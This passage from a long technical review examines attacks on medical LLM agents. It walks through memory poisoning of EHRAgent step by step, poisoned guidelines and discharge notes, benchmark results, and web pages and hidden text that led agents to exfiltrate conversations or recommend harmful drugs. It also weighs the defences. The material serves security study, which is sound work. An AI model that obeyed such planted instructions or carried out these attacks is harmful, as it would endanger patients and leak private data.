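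Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. He asks an ordinary question about A and falsely adds that A's data have moved to B's record. The model repeats this claim as the first step of its reasoning and writes code that looks up B. The software then saves the question, reasoning and code as a past case, so the attacker poisons the memory without editing it directly.

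This first entry isn't much use yet, because its question still contains the odd explanation and a doctor's plain question about A would not match it well. The attacker therefore asks again with a slightly shorter explanation. The agent retrieves the earlier entry as an example, so the shorter explanation is enough to make it look up B again. After a few rounds the attacker can drop the explanation altogether, and the agent stores a normal question about A with a solution that looks up B. The attacker does the same with other questions about A, so that whatever a doctor asks about A later will resemble one of them.

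A doctor who asks for patient A's prescriptions may then get patient B's. AgentPoison needed a special trigger, but here the trigger is patient A's number, which doctors type anyway. The attacker also needs only a login to the agent, with no special rights over its memory.

Dong and colleagues tested this on EHRAgent with GPT-4. They swapped one patient for another in MIMIC-III and one drug for another in eICU, using nine pairs for each dataset. For every pair, the attacker asked 15 questions, shuffled among 50 ordinary ones from other users that were unrelated to the victim patient or drug. The researchers then asked 30 new questions about the victim and counted how many answers contained the redirected reasoning.

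On MIMIC-III, 95.6 percent of the attacker's questions led the agent to produce and store the bad reasoning, and the agent then followed it on 57.0 percent of the later test questions. The second rate ranged from 43 to 77 percent depending on the pair of patients. On eICU, the two rates were 98.5 and 90.0 percent. Accuracy on unrelated questions hardly changed in either database.

The averages that people quote from this work, 98.2 percent for injection and 76.8 percent for attack success, cover six set-ups, only two of which involve health records. The other four use a shopping agent and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions, each with two models. The highest attack success rate, 98.9 percent, comes from shopping. The 76.8 percent average is about 20 percentage points higher than the measured rate for confusing two patients, but lower than the rate for drugs.

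Shi and colleagues had EHRAgent store only successful cases, whereas Dong and colleagues had it store every case, reasoning that a user often can't tell whether the answer to a database question is right. That seems fair, and a stricter rule would not necessarily help. If the software stored only answers the user had approved, the attacker could approve his own.

The experiment included no doctor, so it can't show how many of these mix-ups one would catch. A doctor would notice a pregnancy in a man's record, but would find it much harder to distinguish two elderly patients on similar heart drugs by their prescriptions.

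### What legitimate entries change

A memory with a few dozen entries is very small for a hospital, and Dong and colleagues tested how attack success changes as the memory grows. They used three pairs from each database and kept the number of attack questions the same. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9 percent with 25 ordinary questions to 31.1 percent with 100. On eICU, it stayed between 82 and 96 percent. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to the next, so entries about other patients crowd out the poisoned ones.

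None of those ordinary questions were about the victim, though. In January 2026, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tried the attack on a memory that already contained correct entries about the patient (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*). They used one pair of patients, one test question about the length of an intensive-care stay, and 50 versions of the false explanation.

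When the memory started empty and the agent retrieved three entries per question, the attack worked 62 percent of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the victim, the success rate dropped to about 6 percent on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama.

The attack's success rate rose again when the agent retrieved more entries for each question. With three, five and ten entries retrieved, it was 6, 20 and 38 percent on GPT-4o-mini and 0, 13 and 27 percent on Llama. The memory in these tests held six legitimate entries and four poisoned ones, so an agent that retrieved ten was reading the whole memory. The 38 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4o-mini followed the poisoned entries when it could also see all the legitimate ones.

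Legitimate entries often kept poisoned ones out of the model's input. When the agent retrieved three entries, poisoned ones appeared in only 26 percent of runs. Legitimate entries also made the model less likely to follow the poisoned ones it did receive. With no legitimate entries in memory, the model always received poisoned examples and followed them 62 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent when it received all ten entries.

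Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in practice because a real hospital system contains millions of patient records. But a poisoned entry competes with other entries in the agent's memory, especially those about the same patient, rather than with patient records. A newly admitted patient may well have a long chart but no entries in that memory. For that patient, the test with an empty memory, or Dong and colleagues' test with 100 unrelated questions, may better indicate how likely the attack is to succeed.

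The retest also used a weaker version of the attack. The attacker asked two or four questions instead of 15, and the examples suggest that he never reached the stage of dropping the false explanation. The stored questions therefore still mentioned patient B, so they poorly matched a plain question about A when the agent compared them letter by letter. Sunil and colleagues give this mismatch as the reason that going from two to four attack questions made no real difference. The last rounds of the full MINJA attack are meant to remove it.

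Together, the two papers suggest that the danger depends heavily on the patient. If staff have been asking the agent about a patient for weeks, the correct entries that have built up in its memory provide some protection. However, the retest's figures of 6 percent and zero come from one pair of patients and two small models, so they don't show how much protection a busy hospital's memory would provide.

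### Written, retrieved, acted on

A poisoned entry has to get through three steps before it affects an answer. The agent's software must write it to memory, a later search must retrieve it, and the model must act on it:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

The bar means "given that". If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about half the time. Because the attack needs every step to succeed, a defence can concentrate on whichever step is easiest to block. AgentPoison assumes the first step succeeds, because its attacker writes to the memory directly.

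Several studies from 2026 measured the steps in non-clinical agents, so their rates don't apply to hospitals, but they show which design choices affect each step. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked two general-purpose assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, through documents, emails and web pages that the assistants read. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one poisoned tool result into long series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and compared five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna.

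In the table, ≈ marks figures obtained by multiplying or dividing the published ones.

| Test | Written | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent design, GPT-4o-mini, three of ten entries retrieved (Sunil and colleagues) | Not measured separately | 26% | ≈23% | 6% |
| OpenClaw (Dash and colleagues) | 34% | 17% for this step and the next together | | ≈6% |
| HERMES (Dash and colleagues) | 67% | 65% for this step and the next together | | ≈43% |
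| A-MEM memory (Yang and colleagues) | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% |
| Graphiti memory (Yang and colleagues) | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% |
| Memora memory after about 50 earlier conversations (Yang and colleagues) | 97% | 44% | 12% | 5% |

(The "retrieved" and "overall" figures from Yang and colleagues are shares of all the tasks that came after the poisoned one.)

Whether an agent writes an entry to memory depends mostly on how freely it saves things. HERMES has a looser policy than OpenClaw, and the gap was widest for false statements that read like ordinary facts, such as the false allergy statement in the discharge summary. HERMES saved 64.5 percent of these and OpenClaw saved 8.3 percent. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, ten attempts on OpenClaw would have a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

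The attacker may not need a login. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the user asks the agent a harmless question about an outside text, image or PDF that contains a hidden rule. The agent may store the rule as if it were the user's own preference and apply it in a later task. In a hospital, a letter from another clinic could carry such a rule, and the same thing could happen if the agent's memory saved it.

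Memory designs differ most in how they retrieve entries. HERMES puts its memory into the model's input at the start of every session, so stored entries are always present. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a tool for it. Yang and colleagues tested two other systems, A-MEM and Graphiti. A-MEM searches whole session notes and often retrieves the poisoned one. Graphiti retrieves short statements about how things are related, which can leave out the planted instruction even when the system has stored it word for word.

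Attackers can also target this step. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction. It fills the planted entry with words on a chosen topic so that later questions on that topic retrieve it. The tests covered general memory systems, with health as one of the subject areas. Poisoning had little effect on the safety filter in *Membrane* (2026), which retrieves examples of safe and unsafe requests from its own memory. When 20 percent of the additions were poisoned, the filter retrieved poisoned entries at most 7.5 percent of the time, and the share of attacks that got past it rose from 2.1 to 2.5 percent.

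In Yang and colleagues' first round of tests, models acted on the poisoned entries they received at most 24 percent of the time. Another model then rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system, and with one of those systems, Letta, the rate rose from 24 to 64 percent. Low rates at this step may therefore only mean that nobody has tuned the attack yet.

Even when an attack affects few tasks, the chance that it affects at least one grows with the number of tasks. With about 50 earlier conversations in Memora's memory, the attack affected only 5 percent of later tasks, but 45 percent of runs contained at least one affected task. Letta, which did so badly before, had none in this test. A swapped patient in EHRAgent's memory would matter less often, because it affects only questions about that patient. But staff might ask about the same patient dozens of times during a hospital stay, and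 one wrong medication list could be enough to harm the patient.

Yang and colleagues found that all five systems copied the poison into new memory entries during later sessions. Deleting the original entry would leave those copies behind.

### Defences and how they failed

Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that gives each new memory entry a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model judges whether the code is safe and relevant, and software checks the answer and searches for telltale phrases. The agent stores the entry only if its score is high enough. Later searches lower the scores of older entries and skip any that fall below a threshold. The 101 attack questions in the test tried to redirect one patient's number to another's.

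With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the memory filter rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including legitimate ones, so the memory stayed empty and the agent had nothing to learn from. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the defence accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave each of the 82 a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of them were poisoned. The filter on later searches could not screen out the poisoned entries because it uses the same scores.

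Using one model as both agent and guard was probably part of the problem, because an explanation that misleads the agent may well mislead the guard. The defence even compared answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a hospital could not do, because doctors ask the agent when nobody has the answer to hand. Sunil and colleagues measured what got into the memory but not how many wrong answers followed, so the effect of those 54 entries on the agent's answers is unknown.

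Dong and colleagues had more success with a narrower check. They asked GPT-4o to flag any question that suggested one patient's or drug's data were stored under another's name, and it caught 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU. The same check caught nothing on the shopping and multiple-choice agents, which they consider a fundamental weakness. That failure would not affect a hospital that runs only a records agent, but the hospital should be concerned that they report no false-alarm rate for the check and that an attacker who knew about it would word his questions differently. A general instruction to flag anything risky caught 123 of the MIMIC-III attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 ordinary questions, which is too many false alarms for regular use on a ward.

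Filters built for prompt injection also miss many attacks. PromptArmor, the best one that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84 percent of attacks with explicit signs of manipulation but only 43 percent of those that read like ordinary content. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not help.

Other defences examine the memory itself. A-MemGuard, for example, compares the reasoning that different entries lead to and treats any that differs from the rest as suspect. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), this works when there are few planted entries but fails when the attacker adds enough consistent ones to form a majority. If a patient has two legitimate entries, 15 planted ones would easily do so.

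Another approach attaches a cryptographic signature to each entry, which proves that an authorised component wrote it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a hijacked component with permission to write to memory can sign false entries too. MINJA doesn't require a hijacked component. The agent itself writes the bad entry, so the signature would be genuine. An exact log of the agent's actions would also be accurate, since it did run the code and look up patient B.

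Giving each user a separate memory would stop one user's questions from affecting how the agent handles another's. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over someone else's account. But the attacker would need the account of the specific doctor he wanted to mislead, and taking that over is much harder than using his own. Separate memories would also make the agent less useful, because staff could no longer benefit from one another's solved cases.

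The most promising check for swapped patients would be for ordinary software to compare the patient number in the question with the number in the agent's code before the code runs, and stop if they differ. This doesn't require judging the text. Hospitals sometimes merge duplicate records, so the software would have to look up legitimate changes of number in the hospital's own patient index, which the agent cannot edit. Sunil and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, checking claimed redirections against a protected database. Comparing the question with the code would work less well for swapped drugs, because a question may name a brand while the code correctly searches for the generic name.

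A hospital could also replace the self-updating memory with a fixed set of examples that someone has checked. Shi and colleagues' own figures suggest how much performance the agent might lose. Without its long-term memory, EHRAgent scored about 7 percentage points lower on MIMIC-III overall, and its score on the second-hardest of four levels of questions fell from 50 to 37 percent.

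## False guidelines and notes in retrieved material

An agent whose memory has not been poisoned can still retrieve a false document. Three studies from 2026 tested how language models respond to an altered guideline or hospital note. In each study, the researchers gave the false text to the model directly, so the results show how often a model accepts such text but not how often an attacker could get it to the model.

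### Choosing between a real guideline and an altered one

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 short patient cases from emergency departments and hospital wards. Each case came with a clinical question and two versions of a guideline excerpt, one real and one with a single harmful change, in random order. The model had to pick the more trustworthy version, state its confidence and give a reason. In 10,500 choices, the models picked the altered version 4,266 times, or 40.6 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

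The order of the excerpts had a large effect. The models chose the real guideline 82.3 percent of the time when it came first, but only 36.7 percent when it came second. Order would not have affected a model that judged only the text, and a model that always chose the first excerpt would have scored 100 percent and 0 percent.

Some simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the text mattered. Suppose the models recognised the real guideline in a share c of the choices, took the first excerpt whatever it contained in a share f, and took the second in a share s. Then, in percent:

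c + f = 82.3, c + s = 36.7, c + f + s = 100

This gives c = 19.0, f = 63.3 and s = 17.7. On this reading, content determined roughly one choice in five. The calculation leaves out cases where the model chose the altered text because of something in it, such as a fake citation. The 40.6 percent average also depends on the documents being in random order. If an attacker's document always ranked first, the models would have chosen it 63.3 percent of the time. Search results aren't in random order, and an attacker can write a document to rank high.

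In 67.2 percent of the wrong choices, the model's stated reason was that the two excerpts were equivalent, and in another 17.6 percent it was their order. So the models may have missed the difference and picked the first excerpt because they had to answer, not because they rated it more reliable. A developer could check for this by asking twice with the order reversed. If the answer changes, the model hasn't told the excerpts apart, and the software can pass the question to a person.

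The failure rate also varied with the type of change:

| Change to the guideline | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Removed drug warning | 61.7% |
| Removed allergy information | 54.9% |
| Violated contraindication | 54.9% |
| Wrong dose | 54.2% |
| Wrong patient population | 49.9% |
| False claim of authority | 47.4% |
| Reversed recommendation | 44.2% |
| Planted command | 43.8% |
| Fabricated citation | 39.3% |
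| Label marking it as an old version | 11.9% |

These rates are approximate because the counts behind them sum to 12,002 evaluations and 5,616 failures, although the study had only 10,500 and 4,266. Of the 1,502 surplus evaluations, 1,350 are failures, so the rates by type are probably too high overall. The surplus might come from double counting, though each altered excerpt supposedly contained just one change. Some of the labels also seem loosely applied. One published example of a "dosing error" contains no dose, only an added sentence that puts standardised action ahead of individual checks. The 50-point gap between removed warnings and old-version labels probably holds despite these problems, but the small gaps in the middle of the table may not.

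Models did worst on removed warnings, probably because a deletion leaves nothing odd to read and the model has to compare the excerpts line by line to find it. DeepSeek Reasoner had the best overall accuracy, 78.2 percent, but fell below 50 percent on removed warnings and wrong doses. GPT-4.1 caught 98 percent of the old-version labels but had no advantage on changes of meaning. Stated confidence was also little help in spotting errors, since GPT-4.1-Nano stated at least 0.9 confidence in 85.1 percent of its wrong choices.

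In the test by Omar and colleagues, each model answered once, with no tools, retrieval, memory or chance to correct itself, although they call the models agentic and label the excerpts as tools. A working agent could search again or open the publisher's page. It also seldom has to choose one document, since RAG usually supplies several passages at once. But the test was easier than real use in one way, because the models could always compare the forgery with the genuine version, while a working agent might retrieve only the forgery.

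Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, used a setup closer to ordinary RAG, asking models common health questions and supplying helpful, harmful or deliberately deceptive documents, alone and in combination. Deceptive documents made the answers substantially worse, but the models could stay accurate when helpful evidence was also present. This is more encouraging than the forced-choice results, possibly because these documents took opposite sides on a health question, whereas the guideline pairs could differ by one sentence. A model may well detect that two documents disagree about whether a treatment works but fail to detect that one of them lacks a warning.

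Neither study cleanly separates the effect of the false text from the difficulty of the question. A later benchmark, *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026), pairs poisoned questions with matched clean ones to separate the two. It has 2,400 cases with misleading evidence, including outdated guidelines and reversed contraindications.

### False recommendations in real discharge notes

Omar and two of his co-authors, Nadkarni and Klang, also worked on a larger study of hospital notes and online misinformation, which The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* (2026), two doctors inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes from the MIMIC database. The team also used 140 pieces of misinformation from public forums, along with simulated cases that doctors had validated.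 They tested 20 models in more than 3.4 million runs. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, but Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports 20 models.)

HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted the false content in 50,108 of 158,000 cases, or 31.7 percent. The rate was 46.1 percent for the altered discharge notes and 8.9 percent for the forum posts.

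The neutral prompts told the models to look for errors. Science-Based Medicine quotes one that asks the model to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contains anything medically incorrect. Even so, the models missed nearly half the fabricated advice in the notes. An agent that summarises a note for a doctor usually isn't asked to check for errors, so it would presumably flag even less, though the study didn't test that.

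The acceptance rate counts dangerous and relatively harmless advice equally. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Nadkarni warned in his HCPLive interview that a patient who did this instead of going to an emergency department could die. Other insertions, such as advice to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, would do little harm.

Klang argues that models are influenced less by whether a claim is correct than by how it is written. The gap between 46.1 and 8.9 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the notes and the forum posts contained different claims. People have debunked many myths like those in the forum posts, which included rectal garlic, and a model may have learned the corrections online. Nobody had debunked advice that two doctors had just made up. The models also accepted few of the falsehoods in the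 simulated cases, although those were clinical texts too. Isolating the effect of style would require putting the same claim into a discharge note and a forum post.

The framing tests partly isolate the effect of authority, which was small. Saying that a senior clinician endorsed the claim raised acceptance from about 32 to 35 percent, while saying that many people believed it cut acceptance to 11.9 percent.

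Differences between models were much larger. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, accepted more than 60 percent. Medical training didn't reliably help. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none because it refused to answer almost everything. A hospital could therefore lower its risk considerably by choosing a better model, but a 10.6 percent acceptance rate would still let through a lot of false advice if there were no other safeguards between the note and the patient.

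### Measuring harm to the patient

A model can accept a false statement without giving a harmful answer. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tried to measure the difference in *MPIB*. Their Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark contains 9,697 cases, of which 1,226 are attacks. In 644 of these attacks, the malicious text is in the user's question (direct injection), and in 582 it is in a retrieved document. The other 8,471 cases are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse legitimate requests. The main results come from a held-out tenth of the benchmark, with 67 direct and 64 retrieved attacks for each model and defence setting.

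Every attack that uses retrieved material gives the model at least one poisoned document, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an attacker can get a document retrieved. In a side test with pools of ten documents, ordinary search methods consistently ranked the poisoned one in the top three, but a hospital's knowledge base would contain far more competing documents.

Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, rates each answer's severity from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). A rating of 2 means the answer could mislead and 3 means it could cause serious harm. The Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share of attacks that lead to a rating of 3 or more:

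CHER₃ = attack cases with severity ≥ 3 / all attack cases

The benchmark's attack success rate uses the same ratings but counts every answer rated 2 or higher. When Qwen-2.5-72B itself faced the 64 retrieved attacks without a defence, 34 answers scored at least 2, an attack success rate of 53.1 percent. Five of those scored at least 3, a harm rate of 7.8 percent. The other 29 could mislead a doctor but fell short of serious harm, so judging the model by its attack success rate alone would make it look almost seven times as dangerous.

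The harm rates need care, however, because the judge often returned ratings that the software couldn't read, and Lee and colleagues counted all of these as serious harm. The counts below follow from their published rates:

| Model and attack, no defence | Cases | Rated serious | Rating unreadable | Published harm rate | Harm rate among readable ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, direct | 67 | 34 | 10 | 65.7% | 60% |
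| Qwen-2.5-72B, retrieved | 64 | 5 | 0 | 7.8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, direct | 67 | 23 | 35 | 86.6% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, retrieved | 64 | 22 | 2 | 37.5% | 35% |
| Meditron-70B, direct | 67 | 10 | 53 | 94.0% | 71% |
| Meditron-70B, retrieved | 64 | 29 | 5 | 53.1% | 49% |

Direct attacks look much more harmful than retrieved ones in the published rates. For Qwen-2.5-72B, this holds however the unreadable ratings are treated. For Meditron-70B, a medical model, the 94.0 percent rate for direct attacks counts ten answers that the judge rated serious and 53 whose ratings were unreadable. If most of those 53 answers were harmless, retrieved attacks were more harmful than direct ones for this model.

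The choice of judge matters even more. For direct attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, the share of readable ratings that indicated serious harm was 71.9 percent with the main judge, 20.9 percent with a smaller Qwen model, and zero with Mixtral-8x7B. Two doctors who rated 300 answers agreed 97.3 percent of the time on whether the harm was serious. This supports the severity scale, but as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the automated judge agrees with doctors.

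In July 2026 they added GPT-5.5 as a limited check. None of its 64 answers to retrieved attacks scored 3 or more, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent. However, 26 answers scored 2, meaning they were potentially misleading. The judge also classed about 52 of the 64 as refusals, so at least about 14 refusals were potentially misleading.

Lee and colleagues tested four defences. The first strengthens the system prompt so that the model gives it priority over retrieved text. The second uses a small model to remove malicious commands from the user's question by rewriting it, the third uses a small model to clean retrieved documents, and the fourth does both. Rewriting the question worked best against direct attacks. It had the lowest harm rate, or tied for the lowest, in 10 of 13 models.

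No setting was as consistent against poisoned documents. Cleaning the documents lowered the harm rate for eight models, left it unchanged for three and raised it for two. For Llama-3.1-70B, it reduced the number of harmful cases from 24 to 21 out of 64. Strengthening the system prompt reduced harmful cases from five to one for Qwen-2.5-72B but increased them for several other models. The combined setting made the biggest difference for MedGemma-27B, reducing harmful cases from 17 to six, but 15 of the original 17 were unreadable ratings. For Meditron-70B, it reduced harmful cases from 34 to 24, but the share of harmless questions that the model wrongly refused rose from 16.0 to 33.6 percent. Many of these differences are only a few cases, and some could result from a change in the number of unreadable ratings.

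### Why falsehoods are harder to filter than commands

Many of MPIB's poisoned documents don't need to contain a command to the model. Some of its attack types raise a dose, dismiss a side effect as rare or describe an emergency as non-urgent. A filter that looks for instructions would miss these false claims, just as it would miss the false allergy statement.

Amirshahi and colleagues note that many published attacks are easy to detect because they copy the user's question into the document or reuse a fixed template. But a wrong dose has the same form as a right one, so a filter needs the correct dose for comparison, and hospitals use a knowledge base partly to avoid relying on what a model learned in training. If an attacker deletes a warning, every remaining sentence may be true, so the filter may have no false statement to detect.

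A filter that flags whatever contradicts the rest of the knowledge base would also flag genuine updates. For example, a new guideline that lowers a maximum dose contradicts the older ones, but the hospital needs its agent to follow the new one.

False alarms are a problem even for a fairly good filter. Suppose a knowledge base has 10,000 passages, five of them false, and the filter catches 80 percent of false passages and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound ones. It will flag four false passages and about 200 sound ones. Staff would have to check about 50 sound passages for each false one they found, and each check might require a pharmacist or specialist. They would probably start approving flagged passages without checking them.

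Relying on the model to notice planted commands isn't safe either. In the study by Omar and colleagues, models chose the guideline with a planted command about 44 percent of the time, and some described the command as a sign of a standardised protocol. A hospital can put a separate filter in front of the model to catch commands, but for false claims, checking where the document came from is easier than filtering.

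### What provenance checks can catch

A provenance check needs no medical knowledge. The publisher computes a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs the hash with a private key. The hospital's software then confirms that the document still matches the hash and that the signer's certificate leads back to an authority it trusts. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes the same two checks for media files. If a publisher doesn't sign its guidelines, the hospital can hash them itself when it approves them.

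If an attacker altered a guideline after it was approved, checking its signature would catch any of the ten kinds of change that Omar and colleagues tested. It would catch a removed warning, which the models missed more often than not, as easily as a planted command. The software has to reject documents without a valid signature, because otherwise an attacker can remove the signature.

But as with signed memory entries, a valid signature doesn't make a document true. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested this on a small offline computer that answered general-knowledge questions from signed packs of documents. They gave it a poisoned pack with a valid signature, and the pack passed every check. The computer then answered none of 30 questions correctly, though it had previously got them all right. Fourteen answers contained the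 planted falsehood, and 13 of these also passed checks on whether the retrieved text supported the answer, because the text contained the same falsehood.

The software also has to check whether a document is current. In the same study, it accepted six of nine attacks on the update process when it checked only signatures and hashes, but rejected those six when it also checked version numbers, expiry dates, revocations and compatibility. Without these checks, an old guideline with a genuine signature could replace a newer one that warns of a newly discovered danger.

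New documents are the hardest to judge. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that the most effective defence in tests on building rules was to exclude any document missing from an approved list of hashes. That filter can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, so someone still has to decide which documents to approve. A hospital could have two people approve each update, using software that shows what has changed since the last version, which would make a deleted warning hard to miss.

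A hospital would have to protect the search index as well as the documents. In the building-rules tests, the remaining attacks succeeded through summaries that the software had extracted from poisoned documents when it built its index. The filter blocked the documents but let the summaries through. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) identifies a similar gap in the embeddings, the numbers that the search compares. A signature can show that nobody has changed these numbers since the signing, but not that they match the text they are supposed to represent. Someone who prepares a signed collection could therefore choose numbers that make a particular passage come up first, and the forced-choice results suggest that coming first gives a passage a large advantage. Recomputing the embeddings from the approved text would remove this risk, though it would take some computing time.

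Researchers have paid much less attention to the integrity and provenance of the knowledge base than to attacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks and four mainly about integrity and provenance.

Provenance checks help least with patients' notes. A hospital can approve a few hundred guidelines in advance, but it can't approve every discharge summary before an agent reads it. With the falsely withdrawn penicillin allergy, the check would correctly confirm that the summary arrived unaltered from the other hospital, because the attacker wrote the false statement from inside that hospital's system. A record of which account added the statement would help investigators later. To protect the patient at the time, the agent's software could refuse to withdraw an allergy unless it found the actual test result, which the attacker would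 then also have to forge.

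## Planted text in web pages and tool outputs

Nobody can approve in advance every web page that an agent might find in a search. An agent with tools can also act on a false passage as well as repeat it, for example by sending an email or ordering a scan.

### Web pages that steer a medical agent

In *Emerging Cyber Attack Risks of Medical AI Agents*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an agent web search and an email account. They collected real search results for questions that patients and clinicians might ask, such as where to get affordable genetic testing or what the European guidelines on heart disease recommend, then planted text in those results in a closed test environment. They ran the agent on each of seven models, including three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

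The attacks had four goals. For the first, the researchers added descriptions of things that don't exist, such as a charity that helps families pay for children's organ transplants, and checked whether the agent passed them on. For the other three, they put instructions on a page for the agent to put that page's product at the top of its recommendations, email its conversation with the user to the attacker, or give a malicious link as its source.

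| Model | False information | Promoted product | Stolen conversation | Malicious link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 90% | 34% | 100% | 66% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 75% | 36% | Not reported | 59% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 58% | 21% | Not reported | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% | 18% | 100% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 19% | 39% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 12% | 34% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 | 30% | 7% | 10% | 24% |

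The theft of conversations is the most alarming result, since both DeepSeek models sent the conversation to the attacker in all 471 attacks. It is also the easiest to prevent, because it depended on the agent being allowed to send email without asking the user. The malicious link does nothing until someone clicks it.

Promoting a product succeeded least often, but its effects would be hard to notice, because a patient who asks for the best pill dispenser has no earlier list to compare. Products that the agent already recommended moved up an average of 1.8 to 3.5 places, depending on the model. With o1, the attack also added products that the agent had previously left out in 15 percent of cases.

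The false-information attack differs from the other three because its invented descriptions, as Qiu and colleagues present them, contain no instructions. The researchers attribute Llama 3.2's low rate to its difficulty in following planted instructions, but that explanation doesn't fit this attack well. The model may have used less of what its search returned. Most of the published examples concern products and services, so the 90 percent rate for DeepSeek-R1 doesn't measure how often it would pass on a wrong dose.

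The results only partly support Qiu and colleagues' claim that reasoning models are the most vulnerable. On false information, the three reasoning models averaged 74 percent, and the three other models apart from Llama averaged 73 percent. Reasoning models did worse at resisting product promotion (30 against 16 percent) and malicious links (52 against 38 percent). DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate, or tied for it, on three of the four goals, but o1 passed on less false information and showed fewer malicious links than OpenAI's non-reasoning model, GPT-4o.

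Llama came last on every goal, and here it is more convincing that the model was too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. An agent that struggles to send an email for its user will also struggle to send one for an attacker. If ability were the only factor, agents would get easier to attack as they got better at their work, but later tests suggest otherwise.

### Injected messages in medical advice

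Prompt injection succeeded even more often in a study of medical advice published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a team that included researchers from Asan Medical Center in South Korea, reported a success rate of 94.4 percent. (They are not the Lee and colleagues who built the MPIB benchmark.)

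The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient talks to a model over six turns, and tested three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Software added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment before the model received it. Sometimes the text used the patient's details to promote a remedy such as red ginseng. In the more dangerous scenarios, it cited invented studies or guidelines in favour of a harmful drug. The attack succeeded if the model's next recommendation was the unsafe treatment.

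The study counts 216 dialogues, but half were controls without any injection. The attack succeeded in 102 of the other 108. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini each gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their injected dialogues, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of its 36. After the patient asked about safety, 75 of the 108 dialogues still ended with the unsafe recommendation, but only 14 of those were Haiku's. The follow-up question therefore reduced the number of unsafe recommendations, though it would be unwise to rely on patients to ask it.

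(The abstract also gives a rate of 91.7 percent for the most dangerous scenarios. The figures for the two highest harm levels seem to have changed places, since there were five of these scenarios, which makes 45 dialogues, and the published rate is based on 36. The corrected rate would be 93.3 percent, so little depends on it.)

In October 2025, the team tried a refined attack on three much stronger models. In the only scenario tested, a pregnant woman with nausea asks for help, and hidden text promotes thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. The attack succeeded in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 48 percent, and even a precise rate for thalidomide would not transfer to other drugs. The test does show that the attack could lead these models to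 recommend thalidomide to a pregnant woman, which none of them did in five control runs each.

The position of the hidden text limits these tests more than their small sample does. In both tests, the text was part of the patient's message, as it might be if the patient had installed a malicious browser extension. Developers train models to follow the user's message, so the tests don't show whether the models would follow the same text in a web page or a chart. In MPIB, Qwen-2.5-72B gave seriously harmful answers far more often when the malicious text was in the user's question than when it was in a retrieved document. An attacker who controls the patient's browser could also change the model's answer on the screen without misleading the model.

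The models were tested in conversations about treatment. They had no patient records to read and no way to place an order, and no clinician reviewed their recommendations. The results are a good reason to test patient-facing chatbots more carefully, but the 94.4 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a clinical agent would act on a poisoned record.

### False policies in a simulated clinic

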